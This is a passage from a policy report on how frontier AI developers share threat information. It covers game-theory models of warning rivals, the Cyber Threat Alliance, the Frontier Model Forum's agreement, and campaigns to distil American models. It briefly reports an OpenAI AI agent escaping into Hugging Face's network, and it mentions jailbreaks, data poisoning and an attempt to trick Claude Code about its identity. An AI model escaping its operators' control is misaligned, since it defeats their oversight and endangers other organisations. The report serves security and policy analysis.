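40 + 8 − 15 = 33

Now suppose that they play the game again and again. In each round, an attacker hits one of the two, chosen at random, and that developer decides whether to warn the other. If either one finds out that the other stayed silent, they stop sharing for good. While sharing lasts, each developer has an even chance of being the sender or the recipient, so its average gain per round is

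0.5 × (−7) + 0.5 × 40 = 16.5

How much these future gains matter depends on δ, the weight a developer gives to the next round compared with the present one. If δ is 0.5, a gain in the next round counts for half as much as the same gain now, and a gain in the round after that for a quarter. All the future rounds together are worth

16.5 × (δ + δ² + δ³ + …) = 16.5 × δ / (1 − δ)

By staying silent, the sender saves 7 now. If its rival always finds out, the sender loses all of those future gains. It will therefore send the warning if

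16.5 × δ / (1 − δ) ≥ 7

which means that δ must be at least 7 / 23.5, or about 0.30. Even fairly impatient developers would warn each other.

If the rival finds out only 10% of the time, silence puts only a tenth of the future gains at risk. The condition becomes

0.1 × 16.5 × δ / (1 − δ) ≥ 7

and δ must now be at least 7 / 8.65, or about 0.81. Developers that would have warned each other when they expected to be caught may now stay silent.

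A round lasts from one serious attack to the next, so the weight a developer gives the next round also depends on how often attacks happen. The table is calculated on the assumption that a developer values a gain one year from now at 90% of the same gain today.

| Chance that the rival detects silence | Lowest δ at which sharing holds | Longest gap between attacks at which sharing holds |
|---|---|---|
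| 100% | 0.30 | 11.5 years |
| 50% | 0.46 | 7.4 years |
| 25% | 0.63 | 4.4 years |
| 10% | 0.81 | 2.0 years |
| 5% | 0.89 | 1.1 years |

AI companies may be less patient than this, because a developer can't be sure that its rival, or their agreement, will still exist in a few years. If a developer values next year's gains at 70% of this year's and the chance of detection is 10%, it will keep sharing warnings only if serious attacks happen about every seven months or more often.

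The chance of detection could easily be that low. To catch B staying silent, A has to learn that B had an intruder and knew about it early enough to send a useful warning. The 2023 break-in at OpenAI stayed out of the news for more than a year. From the outside, a rival that hides break-ins looks the same as one that has had none. The table's figures also depend on A finding out before the next attack, and the prospect of being found out several years later would deter B less.

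A can also make the opposite mistake and punish B for hiding an intruder that B hadn't found. If that happened in one round out of five, sharing would last only five rounds on average. A milder penalty, such as a year without warnings, would do less damage after a mistake but would also deter less.

Naghizadeh and Liu studied a larger version of this game, with any number of firms, and called monitoring in such agreements "inevitably imperfect". They proved that sharing can still last if an outside body rates how fully each firm reports, or if the firms have a platform for telling one another whom they suspect of holding back. Their proof allows for some wrong ratings, but it requires the firms to be patient enough, which is difficult when attacks are rare and hard to see.

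These figures also depend on the assumption that B's loss is bad for A. Gordon and colleagues set aside the possibility that a firm profits from its rival's breach, and Naghizadeh and Liu list it among the reasons for silence. Suppose A would win so many of B's customers after a theft that A loses 10 by preventing it, instead of gaining 8. The sender of a warning then loses 25 in total, and the average gain from sharing falls to 7.5 per round. The lowest δ that can sustain sharing rises to 0.77 with perfect detection and 0.97 with 10% detection, so sharing would almost certainly fail.

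Making warnings easier to send would be more reliable. If the burden of sending one fell from 15 to less than 8, A would gain by warning B even if they never dealt with each other again and nobody could detect A's silence. Developers could get closer to this by having their lawyers approve a standard form in advance and by limiting the first message to technical indicators.

### The Cyber Threat Alliance

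Security companies once guarded their information about threats as a competitive advantage. Whitbey (2026) recalls in *Happy 9th Anniversary, CTA* that four direct competitors, Palo Alto Networks, Fortinet, McAfee and Symantec, made a handshake agreement in 2014 to share this information. Their arrangement became the Cyber Threat Alliance, which has been a non-profit since 2017 and was still admitting members in September 2026, when the technology company Ikusi joined (Ikusi, 2026).

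The Cyber Threat Alliance deals with free-riding by making contributions a condition of membership. Computerworld Australia's *Cyber Threat Alliance says it's good to share* (2017) reported that each member had to earn at least 10,000 points a day. An algorithm gave five points for an indicator that the alliance hadn't seen before and ten for each piece of context, such as the likely attacker or the targeted industry. A member that supplied one piece of context with every new indicator would have needed about 667 new indicators a day. Members can't pay instead of contributing, according to Palo Alto Networks' *We Can’t Do It Alone*, which rules out "pay-to-play".

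Each contribution carries the name of the company that sent it, which discourages careless submissions. The alliance also discourages members from sharing details of victims. Daniel later told SC Media that the alliance grades what its members submit each week and could expel a freeloader, but had never needed to.

Daniel's best example of a benefit is WannaCry, a ransomware attack that spread around the world in 2017. Security companies assumed it was arriving by email and kept looking for the messages. When the alliance's members compared findings, they learned that none of them had seen such an email, and they began looking for another route. Daniel estimated that sharing this information shortened the response by 24 to 72 hours. The estimate comes from the head of the alliance, but the example illustrates how rivals can learn by telling one another what they have looked for and not found.

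The alliance's conditions make cooperation easy to sustain in a repeated game. Its members share more than 10 million indicators a month, according to Virus Bulletin's *Threat intelligence sharing in practice*, so they interact often. A member that stops contributing soon falls below the required minimum, and the others can find out within days.

Attacks on model weights are too rare for a quota of this kind. A developer might go a year without finding a serious one, and a daily or weekly minimum would either penalize it or encourage it to send junk. A quota also measures only what members send, so a developer could earn all its points with the addresses of ordinary phishing sites while saying nothing about an intruder it had found near its weights. Jenkins acknowledges that even the alliance's members don't share everything.

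A regular exchange of less sensitive information could still support the rare warnings, because a developer caught hiding an attack would lose access to both. Suppose that developers have a 10% chance of detecting silence and give the next round a weight of 0.7. Sharing would fail in the original game. But if the regular exchange were worth another 13.5 per round to each developer, the expected penalty for silence would just equal the 7 that silence saves:

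0.1 × (16.5 + 13.5) × 0.7 / 0.3 = 7

Frontier developers could fill such an exchange with warnings about poisoned software packages, phishing attempts on their researchers and fake job applicants. They probably see these much more often than attacks on their weights.

For attacks on weights, a duty to report each attack would suit developers better than a quota. Each developer could promise to warn the others within a set time of finding an intruder near its weights, and a senior executive could sign a quarterly statement that there was nothing else to report. A developer that wanted to hide an attack would have to lie in writing, and an outside auditor could compare the statements with its incident records. Lawyers would probably resist, since a false or mistaken statement could be used against the company in court.

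## The Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement

Most of the leading American developers already have a private channel for warning one another. The Frontier Model Forum, the non-profit they fund, runs it under an agreement that all six of its members have signed. The agreement gives members a lawyer-approved way to warn one another about an intruder, but lets each member decide whether to use it.

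### From a mandate to an agreement

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. *Advancing frontier AI safety and security*, a version of the Forum's home page that names only the four founders, lists three mandates: identifying best practices, supporting research and helping companies and governments share information.

The third mandate took the longest to carry out. The Frontier Model Forum spent about a year working out with its members' experts and lawyers what the companies could share and what legal protection they needed, according to its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. Meanwhile, it tried a simpler kind of notice, briefing researchers at the other companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and when OpenAI published reports on malicious uses of its models. The companies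 were publishing this material anyway, so the briefings did not test whether a developer would tell its rivals something embarrassing.

The Forum announced the signed agreement on 28 March 2025. It published a progress update in February 2026 and the issue brief in May 2026. The brief separates information sharing from incident reporting and response, and lists what recipients may do with shared information. In June 2026 the Forum's executive director described the arrangement to a US House subcommittee as a voluntary "side agreement" to which every member is a party (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*).

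### Three categories and nine uses

Anything a member shares must fall into one of three categories. The first is vulnerabilities, meaning flaws that could undermine a frontier model's safety, security or intended function. Examples are jailbreaks and data poisoning (tampering with a model's training data).

The second category is threats. The Frontier Model Forum's February update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, defines them as attempts to gain unauthorised access to frontier models or to manipulate them. Members may share information about possible threat actors, the routes they use and technical indicators. This category includes warnings about attacks on model weights and about intruders who want to alter a model secretly rather than copy it.

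The third category, capabilities of concern, covers abilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Forum's examples are offensive hacking, acting autonomously, and helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. If A found B's escaped AI agent in its own network, as Hugging Face found OpenAI's in July 2026, A's message to B would probably fit this category even if the agent was not targeting A's models.

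A notice that model weights have been stolen might need two categories, because the theft is unauthorised access to a model, while a description of what the thief can now do with it concerns the model's capabilities. The Forum hasn't said whether it had such notices in mind.

Recipients may use shared information only in the nine ways listed in the Frontier Model Forum's May brief. The table applies them to the earlier example, in which an attacker slips malicious code into an update that A and B receive from the same supplier.

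| Permitted use | What the Forum allows | What B could do with A's warning |
|---|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Better detection, indicators of compromise and profiles of attackers | Search its logs for the attacker's server and block it |
| Monitoring and detection systems | Better systems for spotting odd behaviour, unauthorised access or misuse | Set an alarm for the way the intruder moved through A's network |
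| Vulnerability assessments | Finding and repairing security gaps in the recipient's own systems | Check for the poisoned version, remove it and replace exposed passwords |
| Incident response | Preparing procedures and countermeasures in advance | Write a plan for the next poisoned update |
| Safety guidance development | Internal policies directly related to AI safety and security | Make staff wait before installing new software releases |
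| Model evaluations | Safety and security tests, including simulated attacks | Rehearse the same attack against its own defences |
| Safeguards | Defences against known methods, such as adversarial inputs or data poisoning | Little, unless the intruder also tampered with training data |
| Safe development of models | Safety-specific training methods, such as synthetic data that fixes a known gap | Little |
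| Safety research | Research that supports responsible development and independent evaluations | Little at first, though the case might later be worth studying |

Most of the urgent work falls under detection, monitoring and vulnerability assessment. The brief limits incident response to preparing "in advance", so B's response team would have to rely on the other categories if the intruder were already in B's systems. This limit is unlikely to stop anyone in practice, since searching for the attacker's server counts as threat detection whether or not B has been attacked.

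The list gives A some protection against the misuse that companies fear, because B would not be allowed to use the warning to win over A's customers or to improve its own models' general abilities. But A would still have to detect and prove any misuse, and the Forum has not described any penalty.

None of the nine uses clearly covers passing the warning on. B would probably have to ask A before sending A's list of addresses to the supplier or to another company it thought was at risk. A should therefore contact the supplier itself. B can still report whatever it finds on its own machines.

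The limit on uses may also matter for members that rent out computers. Suppose B is Amazon, and A's warning names a server that the attacker is using. Amazon could block the server for the machines that hold its own models. It could also block it for every cloud customer, including banks and small AI companies outside the Forum. The wording on monitoring systems seems broad enough to allow this, but the brief also describes all the permitted uses as ways to make frontier AI safer and more secure, and a bank's payment system isn't frontier AI. The Forum could remove the doubt by stating that members may protect their customers too.

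### Whether A may send the warning, and whether it must

The threats category clearly allows A to share what it knows by day 3, when it has traced the intruder towards the servers that hold its weights. By then A can describe an attempt at unauthorised access to a frontier model, along with attack methods and indicators.

The position is less clear at hour 6, when a cautious lawyer could reasonably ask whether the incident is yet a threat to frontier AI. A has found a poisoned package and a connection to an unknown server, but doesn't know whether the attacker has any interest in AI models. Thousands of other companies may have installed the same package.

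A has no apparent duty to send a warning at either point. The Forum consistently calls the agreement voluntary, and the February update says it "enables" signatories to share. As far as anyone outside can tell, A could detect an intruder approaching its weights, tell no one and remain a member in good standing. Amazon has promised in its safety framework to share threat patterns and indicators through the Forum, but it can change that framework.

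The main difference from the Cyber Threat Alliance is that the Alliance requires its members to contribute. The Forum has not announced a quota, or an alternative better suited to rare attacks, such as a deadline for reporting an intruder near the weights or a signed statement that a member has nothing to report. If developers stay silent because warning a rival has drawbacks, the agreement helps by reducing them. Members' lawyers don't have to negotiate terms during an attack, for example, but the agreement does little to make staying silent riskier.

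### What "unique to frontier AI" means

The Forum introduced the agreement as covering threats, vulnerabilities and capability advances "unique to frontier AI", and it still uses the phrase. Read strictly, this would exclude many attacks on model weights, because the attackers may use only methods that are used against every kind of company, such as stealing passwords, exploiting software flaws and bribing employees.

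The phrase could refer to the attacker's method or to the target. The definition of threats supports the second reading, because it covers any attempt to reach or manipulate a frontier model, whatever the method. The examples also support it, since cyber-threat indicators are mostly ordinary things such as network addresses and file signatures, and members would have almost nothing to share under that heading if only new methods counted. A channel limited to new methods would also be useless against most thieves, because most of the 38 routes to model weights in RAND's 2024 study are variations on conventional hacking, spying and theft.

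Some evidence supports a narrower reading. The May brief describes the scope as "deliberately narrow" and aims it at risks that are difficult to address through channels built for more general AI. Companies can already learn about a poisoned software library in other ways, including public alerts from security firms and CISA. The Forum may not want its members to repeat those alerts to one another. Meserole, too, urged Congress to favour "signal rather than volume".

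Together, the published descriptions suggest that the agreement covers an ordinary network intrusion aimed at stealing model weights. It is harder to tell whether it covers intrusions in which the attacker wants something else or the aim is not yet known.

Neither the hacker who entered OpenAI's messaging systems in 2023, nor Linwei Ding at Google, nor the gang that attacked Mercor is known to have gained access to a frontier model. Read literally, the Forum's definition of a "threat" therefore excludes all three thefts. Yet each would have interested rival developers, who hold similar secrets and, in Mercor's case, used the same supplier.

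A member could argue that such an intruder is a "potential" threat actor, a term the Forum uses. That argument is strongest early, before the victim has established what the attacker wanted. It weakens as the investigation continues without finding any interest in models, and by then the warning has lost most of its urgency.

The Forum could settle the matter by adopting a presumption. If an unknown intruder has running code or a working password inside a network connected to frontier models, members could treat the intrusion as a threat to those models until they have good reason to think otherwise. The presumption would not cover ordinary phishing emails that nobody opened, which would limit the number of warnings. It would also let A send its first message at hour 6 instead of on day 3.

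A can still give B a warning that falls outside the agreement, but it would do so without the confidentiality terms, limits on use and antitrust precautions that the Forum built into its channel. Those protections are what make lawyers willing to approve a call to a competitor.

### What the members have shared

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum reported that its members had "successfully shared" the kinds of information the agreement covers, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the exchange to develop guidance and test data on dual-use prompts, requests whose answers could help with either legitimate work or an attack. In May it called the first year's results promising and reported that shared information had led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies.

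This shows that the channel works for some purposes. Jailbreaks are an obvious success, since a jailbreak that works on one company's model may work on another's, and the company that reports it loses little. Reporting an intruder is more embarrassing and more urgent, and none of the Forum's specific examples involves an intruder. Its general statement covers all three categories, so members may well have exchanged warnings about intruders too. In the one publicly reported case where members pooled information about a common adversary, the threat was distillation rather than an intrusion.

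The Forum has not published the agreement, or said how many warnings members have sent, how quickly they sent them or whether any concerned model weights. It is also unclear who receives the warnings. The early briefings went to researchers, and the May brief describes bringing together the teams that build technical solutions to each risk. An urgent warning, such as an attacker's server address, needs to reach a security team that is on duty, even at night, rather than a researcher who studies jailbreaks. The Forum has not said whether its members keep such a contact.

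Other terms of the agreement would affect A's decision to report an intruder. The agreement may allow a sender to stay anonymous, or let A message B without including the other four members. It may also set out what happens if a member leaks a warning. The members presumably know these terms, but outsiders can't judge whether they would make a nervous executive more or less willing to share.

Some of this secrecy is sensible. The Cyber Threat Alliance can publish its monthly total because millions of indicators reveal nothing about any one member. If the Forum announced that members had sent one warning about model weights in a year, reporters would ask six companies which of them had been attacked. But the Forum could publish the median time between finding an intruder and warning the others, once it had enough cases, or the results of a practice exercise with an invented attack. Even if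 there had never been a real warning, an exercise would test whether a message reaches the right people at each company within hours, and nobody would have to admit to a break-in.

### Who is in the Forum and who is not

The Forum's six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to US agencies, Chinese firms tried to copy the models of four developers in 2026. Three of those developers are Forum members. The fourth, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), which makes Grok, is not a member, so a warning sent through the Forum would not reach it.

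Membership would have helped in some recent cases but not in others. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, all Forum members, were customers of Mercor when hackers attacked it in March 2026. They could have shared information about the breach under the agreement if they considered it a threat to their models. In May, the TanStack worm reached both OpenAI and the French developer Mistral, which is not a member. If OpenAI had detected the worm first, it would have needed another way to tell Mistral.

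Smaller developers may gain more from warnings than the members do, because they have smaller security teams and see fewer attacks. They also have less information to share in return. If the Forum admitted many of them, the members might feel that they were giving away information for nothing, and each additional company could leak a warning. A second tier could avoid much of this by giving smaller companies indicators and instructions, but not the account of how far the intruder got at A.

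Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax are also outside the agreement. They use much of the same free software as the American companies and could be compromised by the same poisoned package. Many of their best models are already public, but they also have unreleased models and training methods to protect. The obstacle is a lack of trust, because US agencies accuse China-based AI companies of copying American models, and some of the intruders American developers most fear work for the Chinese state. A detailed warning to a company in Beijing might reach the attacker. Export controls could also create a legal problem, and Meserole asked Congress for clearer guidance on what companies may share under them. A public alert is more realistic when a threat endangers developers in both countries.

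### Plans to extend the agreement

In February 2026 the Forum planned to try voluntary sharing with non-member companies, "starting with other frontier AI companies". It also wanted secure channels to governments and other industries, and a way to distribute safety tools too sensitive to publish. In May it was still working on the expansion and described the existing exchange among its members as a pilot.

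In March 2025 the Forum restricted sharing to its member firms. *FMF Information Sharing*, its standing page on the subject, repeats the three categories in almost the same terms but no longer includes that restriction. This small change in wording is the clearest since then. The Forum may have dropped the restriction to make room for the pilot, but it has not named any outside participant, and in September 2026 the February update was still the latest news item it listed. SpaceXAI, Mistral and the Chinese companies were not known to have joined by December.

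Three members, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, also plan to create a standards body by early 2027 that would operate without government oversight, The Information reported in September in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, says it is modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. It would set standards for testing models, reporting safety incidents and certifying auditors. A common standard for incident reports might make it easier to compare what each company discloses, and a certified auditor could check whether a company had failed to disclose an intrusion. But the founders have not decided what powers the body would have, and nothing published so far gives it a role in passing on urgent warnings.

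### Other channels for a warning

Governments and companies have proposed several other ways to share information about attacks. They differ in who would receive a warning, and most have not been set up yet.

| Channel | Who would take part | Use for an attack on weights | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Forum's agreement | Six American companies | Direct warnings between rivals | In use since 2025 |
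| AI information-sharing centre | US agencies, critical infrastructure and perhaps AI developers | Depends on whether developers are included | No launch date |
| Gold Eagle | US agencies, AI developers and essential services | Limited, because it concentrates on software flaws | In use since July 2026 |
| AI threat fusion centre | US government and frontier developers | Could add secret intelligence about attackers | A proposal |
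| SAFE exchange | Technology companies, including makers of open models | Lessons from incidents and near misses | A draft |
| Paris Call alerts | Governments and companies that signed | Could reach developers outside the Forum | A promise, with no mechanism |

In its 2025 AI Action Plan, the US government called on the Department of Homeland Security, the Commerce Department's AI standards centre and the White House cyber office to set up an AI information-sharing centre, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Finance, water, health care and other industries already have such centres. In February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, described the plan for the AI centre as a "pre-decisional memo" and said he knew of no timetable (Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*, 2026). Officials were still choosing between several designs and did not want to duplicate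 what companies had already built.

The centre's prospects have not obviously improved since. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, reported in November that CISA was missing from the president's new AI task force, and that experts thought the group might struggle to work with critical infrastructure operators without it. Johnson (2026), in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, covered an August proposal for the government to treat AI as critical infrastructure, with CISA as the lead agency for protecting models and data centres. That would answer the objection that the planned centre leaves out the companies whose models thieves want.

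Gold Eagle, a different federal body, started faster. The White House created it by executive order in June 2026, and by July it was receiving reports of software vulnerabilities and deciding which to fix first, according to CyberScoop. The Treasury manages it, with help from CISA, the Defense Department and others. It brings AI developers together with companies that provide essential services (Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says*, 2026). If A's intruder had used an unknown flaw in common software, Gold Eagle would be a sensible place to report it, but it would help less if the intruder had stolen a password.

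Hersman's AI threat fusion centre would address a gap that companies can't fill themselves, since much of what governments know about hostile actors is classified. Hersman notes that three American think tanks have made related proposals, including one for a single federal point to gather information about AI risks. Hersman is concerned with misuse more broadly, especially in biology, where government and industry have no established way to exchange such information. They do have one in cybersecurity, at least for information that isn't secret. A fusion centre would therefore add most to a warning about weights when an intelligence agency knew something that A did not, such as which developer the attacker planned to target next.

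Meserole told Congress that strengthening existing trusted channels would be faster and more effective than creating new institutions, and pointed out that many developers also have voluntary arrangements with the US government. He runs one of the existing channels, so he has an interest in this conclusion, but the slow progress of the information-sharing centre supports his claim about speed. The case for a new institution is stronger for classified intelligence and for companies that are not members of the Forum, because the Forum can't help with either.

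The Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE, comes from the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 100 organisations that Nvidia launched in July 2026. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat wrote the draft, which the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) opened for comment on 4 August. They modelled the exchange on the confidential system that American aviation staff use to report safety problems to NASA. Members would report incidents and near misses involving AI systems, and the exchange would notify affected organisations, look for recurring failures and publish advice. Its reviews would cover suppliers as well as models, so they would probably include the poisoned update in the example.

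The proposed deadlines suit learning from incidents better than urgent defence. Cybersecurity Dive reported that members would have four business days to tell the exchange about an incident and 30 days to publish a preliminary report. If A found the intruder on a Friday, its report would not be due until the following Thursday. In the second LiteLLM attack, in October 2026, the attacker was testing stolen logins within about four and a half hours. SAFE might be more useful for reporting attacks that fail. Jacob Krell, a security director quoted in Muncaster (2026), *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, expects near misses to be the most valuable reports because companies never publish them.

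OpenAI and Anthropic were not members of the alliance in August. In September Nvidia handed it to the Linux Foundation, a neutral home for shared software projects, and the alliance had not yet produced SAFE but expected to (Techzine's *Open Secure AI Alliance moves to the Linux Foundation*). The move might make it easier for Nvidia's competitors to join. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft already back another of the foundation's projects, Akrites, which coordinates fixes to important free software. If the supplier in the example maintained a free library, A could report the problem to Akrites and also warn B directly.

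The Paris Call, which governments and companies signed on 9 November 2026, has the most ambitious aims but the least detail on how to achieve them. Its signatories commit to "information sharing, reporting and early warning systems". The text, published by Government.nl as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), expressly mentions sharing between AI companies. It covers serious cyber incidents, failures to control AI systems and earlier signs of serious harm, which could include a failed attack on a developer's weights. But the signatories only "recognize the value" of better arrangements and of exploring whether a new mechanism would help. They set no deadline and chose no one to receive the alerts. The French group CeSIA thinks the declaration is too weak, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*.

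The declaration's list of signatories is the most useful part for this purpose, because it includes both members and non-members of the Forum. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed, as did Mistral, Cohere and Hugging Face. Amazon, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI were missing from the first published lists. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) includes the Japanese developer Sakana AI, which the Dutch version omits, while the Dutch version has three more governments, among them Britain and Japan. The Canadian page describes the declaration as still open to new endorsements. If the signatories build an alert system, OpenAI could use it to warn Mistral about the next worm, but would still need the Forum to reach Google.

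## The campaigns to copy American models through their outputs

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic shared information to detect adversarial distillation by Chinese companies, which they accused of training models on the outputs of American ones. This is the only publicly reported case of rival frontier developers pooling information about a common adversary, and it did not involve breaking in to steal weights.

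### Three disclosures in February 2026

OpenAI described the problem on 12 February 2026 in a letter to a House committee on competition with China, and Google covered it the same day in a report on how attackers use AI. On 23 February, Anthropic published the most detailed account, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

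That is an average of about 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach without trying to copy anything, so Anthropic had to look for patterns across accounts. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests at coordinated times. Many of the prompts were harmless on their own, such as an instruction to act as an expert data analyst. But when hundreds of linked accounts send tens of thousands of variations on one prompt, somebody is probably collecting training data.

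The requests also showed which capabilities each company wanted to copy. DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, which is useful for teaching another model to reason. MiniMax concentrated on programming, and it redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with those of unrelated customers. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, a new one took its place.

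Anthropic identified the companies by comparing network addresses and request metadata, which in DeepSeek's case led to specific researchers. In some cases "industry partners" confirmed they had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Anthropic did not name these partners, which could have been cloud providers or rival developers. It also said it was sending technical indicators to other AI labs, so some sharing between rivals had begun at least six weeks before the press reported it.

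Anthropic competes with the companies it accused, and in its post it used the findings to argue for American export controls on AI chips, as a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai pointed out. Fortune (2026) asked where standard industry practice begins, since every large developer distils its own models. The false accounts and the evasion of Anthropic's regional ban make this case easier to judge than most.

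### What the rivals shared in April

On 6 April, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies had begun sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum to detect distillation. The story relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter. According to a summary in Claw Times, OpenAI confirmed it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment.

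Anthropic's mention of technical indicators is the best public clue to what the companies exchanged. Nobody outside the companies knows whether the indicators were lists of accounts, network addresses or something more detailed, how often the companies sent them, or whether a rival's tip ever led one of them to close an account. It is also unclear whether Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, the Forum's other members, took part. Amazon and Microsoft could be especially helpful because they run cloud platforms, and distillers also reach American models through such platforms.

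The companies had a strong commercial reason to cooperate. American officials estimated that the developers were losing billions of dollars in sales a year, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google team up against unauthorized Chinese model copying*. This estimate depends on a guess about how many users of cheap Chinese models would otherwise have paid American prices.

On 23 April Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House's science and technology office, accused China of industrial-scale distillation in a memo covered by Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In the memo he also promised that the government would tell American AI companies about foreign distillation attempts and help them coordinate, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Tips from the government could be valuable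 because each developer sees only the requests that reach its own models.

### What the Forum's members could discuss

Six weeks later, on 4 June, Forum director Chris Meserole gave a less encouraging picture of this cooperation in testimony to the House subcommittee on cybersecurity and infrastructure protection. Representative Vince Fong asked what leverage China would gain if the world came to depend on its freely downloadable models, and what the United States should do to prevent that.

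Meserole answered that the lead of American models over foreign ones had shrunk from between 12 and 18 months to roughly four to six months, and he connected this to distillation. He said the information needed to counter distillation was scattered among many companies. But the Forum had taken "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discussing how to identify it, and its members had not discussed how to counter it. The transcript is in Hendrix (2026), *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*.

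Near the end of the hearing, the chairman, Andy Ogles, asked the witnesses whether antitrust law worried them. Meserole repeated that the members had not talked about countermeasures, and blamed a lack of clarity about what the law allows. Meserole also asked for guidance on distillation specifically, in a footnote to the written testimony.

Two developers might compare signs of a distillation campaign, such as a payment card that appears on hundreds of accounts. They might also agree to counter it by cutting off the same reseller or demanding the same identity documents from new customers. Their lawyers have more reason to worry about these agreements than about comparing signs, because the agreements affect who can buy the companies' products and on what terms.

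The Forum's claims of success don't contradict this testimony. When it reported in February that members had "successfully shared" information, its examples included jailbreaks and security flaws. Meserole told Congress in a written statement that the Forum had "successfully established" a sharing mechanism, but that doesn't show that anyone used it to catch a distiller.

Just Security gives the most pessimistic account, saying that American companies "are not collaborating with each other to stop" distillation. Its contributors had drafted a legislative proposal on the subject, so they have an interest in showing that current law hinders collaboration. They acknowledge that the Forum has made some sharing possible.

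These accounts can all be true if OpenAI, Google and Anthropic share signs of distillation but each decides alone how to respond. Meserole said he could speak only for the Forum, so some companies may also have talked directly.

A developer can do a lot without its rivals' agreement. Sandra Joyce, the head of Google's threat intelligence group, told the same hearing that in January Google had taken down IPIDEA, a network that disguises traffic by routing it through home internet connections. She said more than 500 threat actors had been using it for distillation and to hide their locations. The takedown would also have helped any other developer whose models were being copied through IPIDEA.

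### The September advisory and China's response

The US government published its own findings in a September 2026 advisory, which Stan (2026) reported on the 9th in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The NSA, CISA and FBI named the three companies that Anthropic had accused and added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. They concluded that the six had extracted billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, since at least late 2024. The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of this.

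Much of the evidence lists the American models each company copied and sometimes the model it was training. Moonshot, for example, used data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to develop its own software and tried to trick the tool into identifying as a MiniMax product.

Some of the advisory's details are imprecise. It dates DeepSeek's copying to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the models it lists include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in August and September 2025. Its list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI publishes openly. These problems don't undermine the main accusation, which agrees with what Anthropic found about three of the companies. However, that agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the agencies may have relied partly on the developers' own evidence.

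The agencies also claim that distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy. Toner had told the Senate in April that distillation was unlikely, based on public evidence, to be the main reason Chinese developers were keeping up. The agencies may know more from classified sources, but a list of copied models can't show how much the copying contributed.

*US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that China warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models. That threat doesn't show whether the accusations are true. After the White House memo in April, a commentator quoted by ASIS International had argued that such beliefs were shaping American policy "whether fully substantiated or not".

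The advisory recommends that AI developers, cloud platforms and companies that resell access to several models compare what they see. Distillers spread their requests across providers, and their software switches automatically to another route when one is blocked, so a developer that acts alone may just push a campaign towards its rivals. Sharing has limits, because a distiller can avoid the developers by buying other people's conversations with their models, a route Martindale describes as elusive.

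### The data that would expose a campaign

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, has identified four kinds of data that American companies could usefully share, according to Just Security. A competitor could also learn a great deal about the sender's customers from this data.

| Data | How it helps find distillers | What it may reveal about customers |
|---|---|---|
| Account indicators, such as payment or sign-up details | Links accounts at different developers to one buyer | Who they are and how they pay |
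| Network origins | Finds traffic from the same reseller or proxy | Where they are, and who else shares their connection |
| Behaviour patterns | Picks out coordinated timing or heavy use of one skill | How much they use the model, and for what |
| Hashed prompts | Shows that two developers received the same prompt | What they wrote, if someone can guess it |

Hashing a prompt turns it into a short code, so developer B can check for a match without A sending the text. But the code changes if the distiller alters a single word, and the campaigns Anthropic found used many variations. Methods that give similar codes to similar prompts would catch more of these variations, but would also reveal more about what customers wrote. Even an ordinary hash doesn't guarantee secrecy, because B can guess a prompt, compute its code and see whether it matches.

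If A shared a list of its heaviest users and what they do with the model, B's sales staff could use it to find customers. A can reduce this risk by sharing data only about accounts it already believes are fraudulent. It can't eliminate the risk, because resellers mix distillers' requests with those of other customers, some of whom may not know how the reseller got its access.

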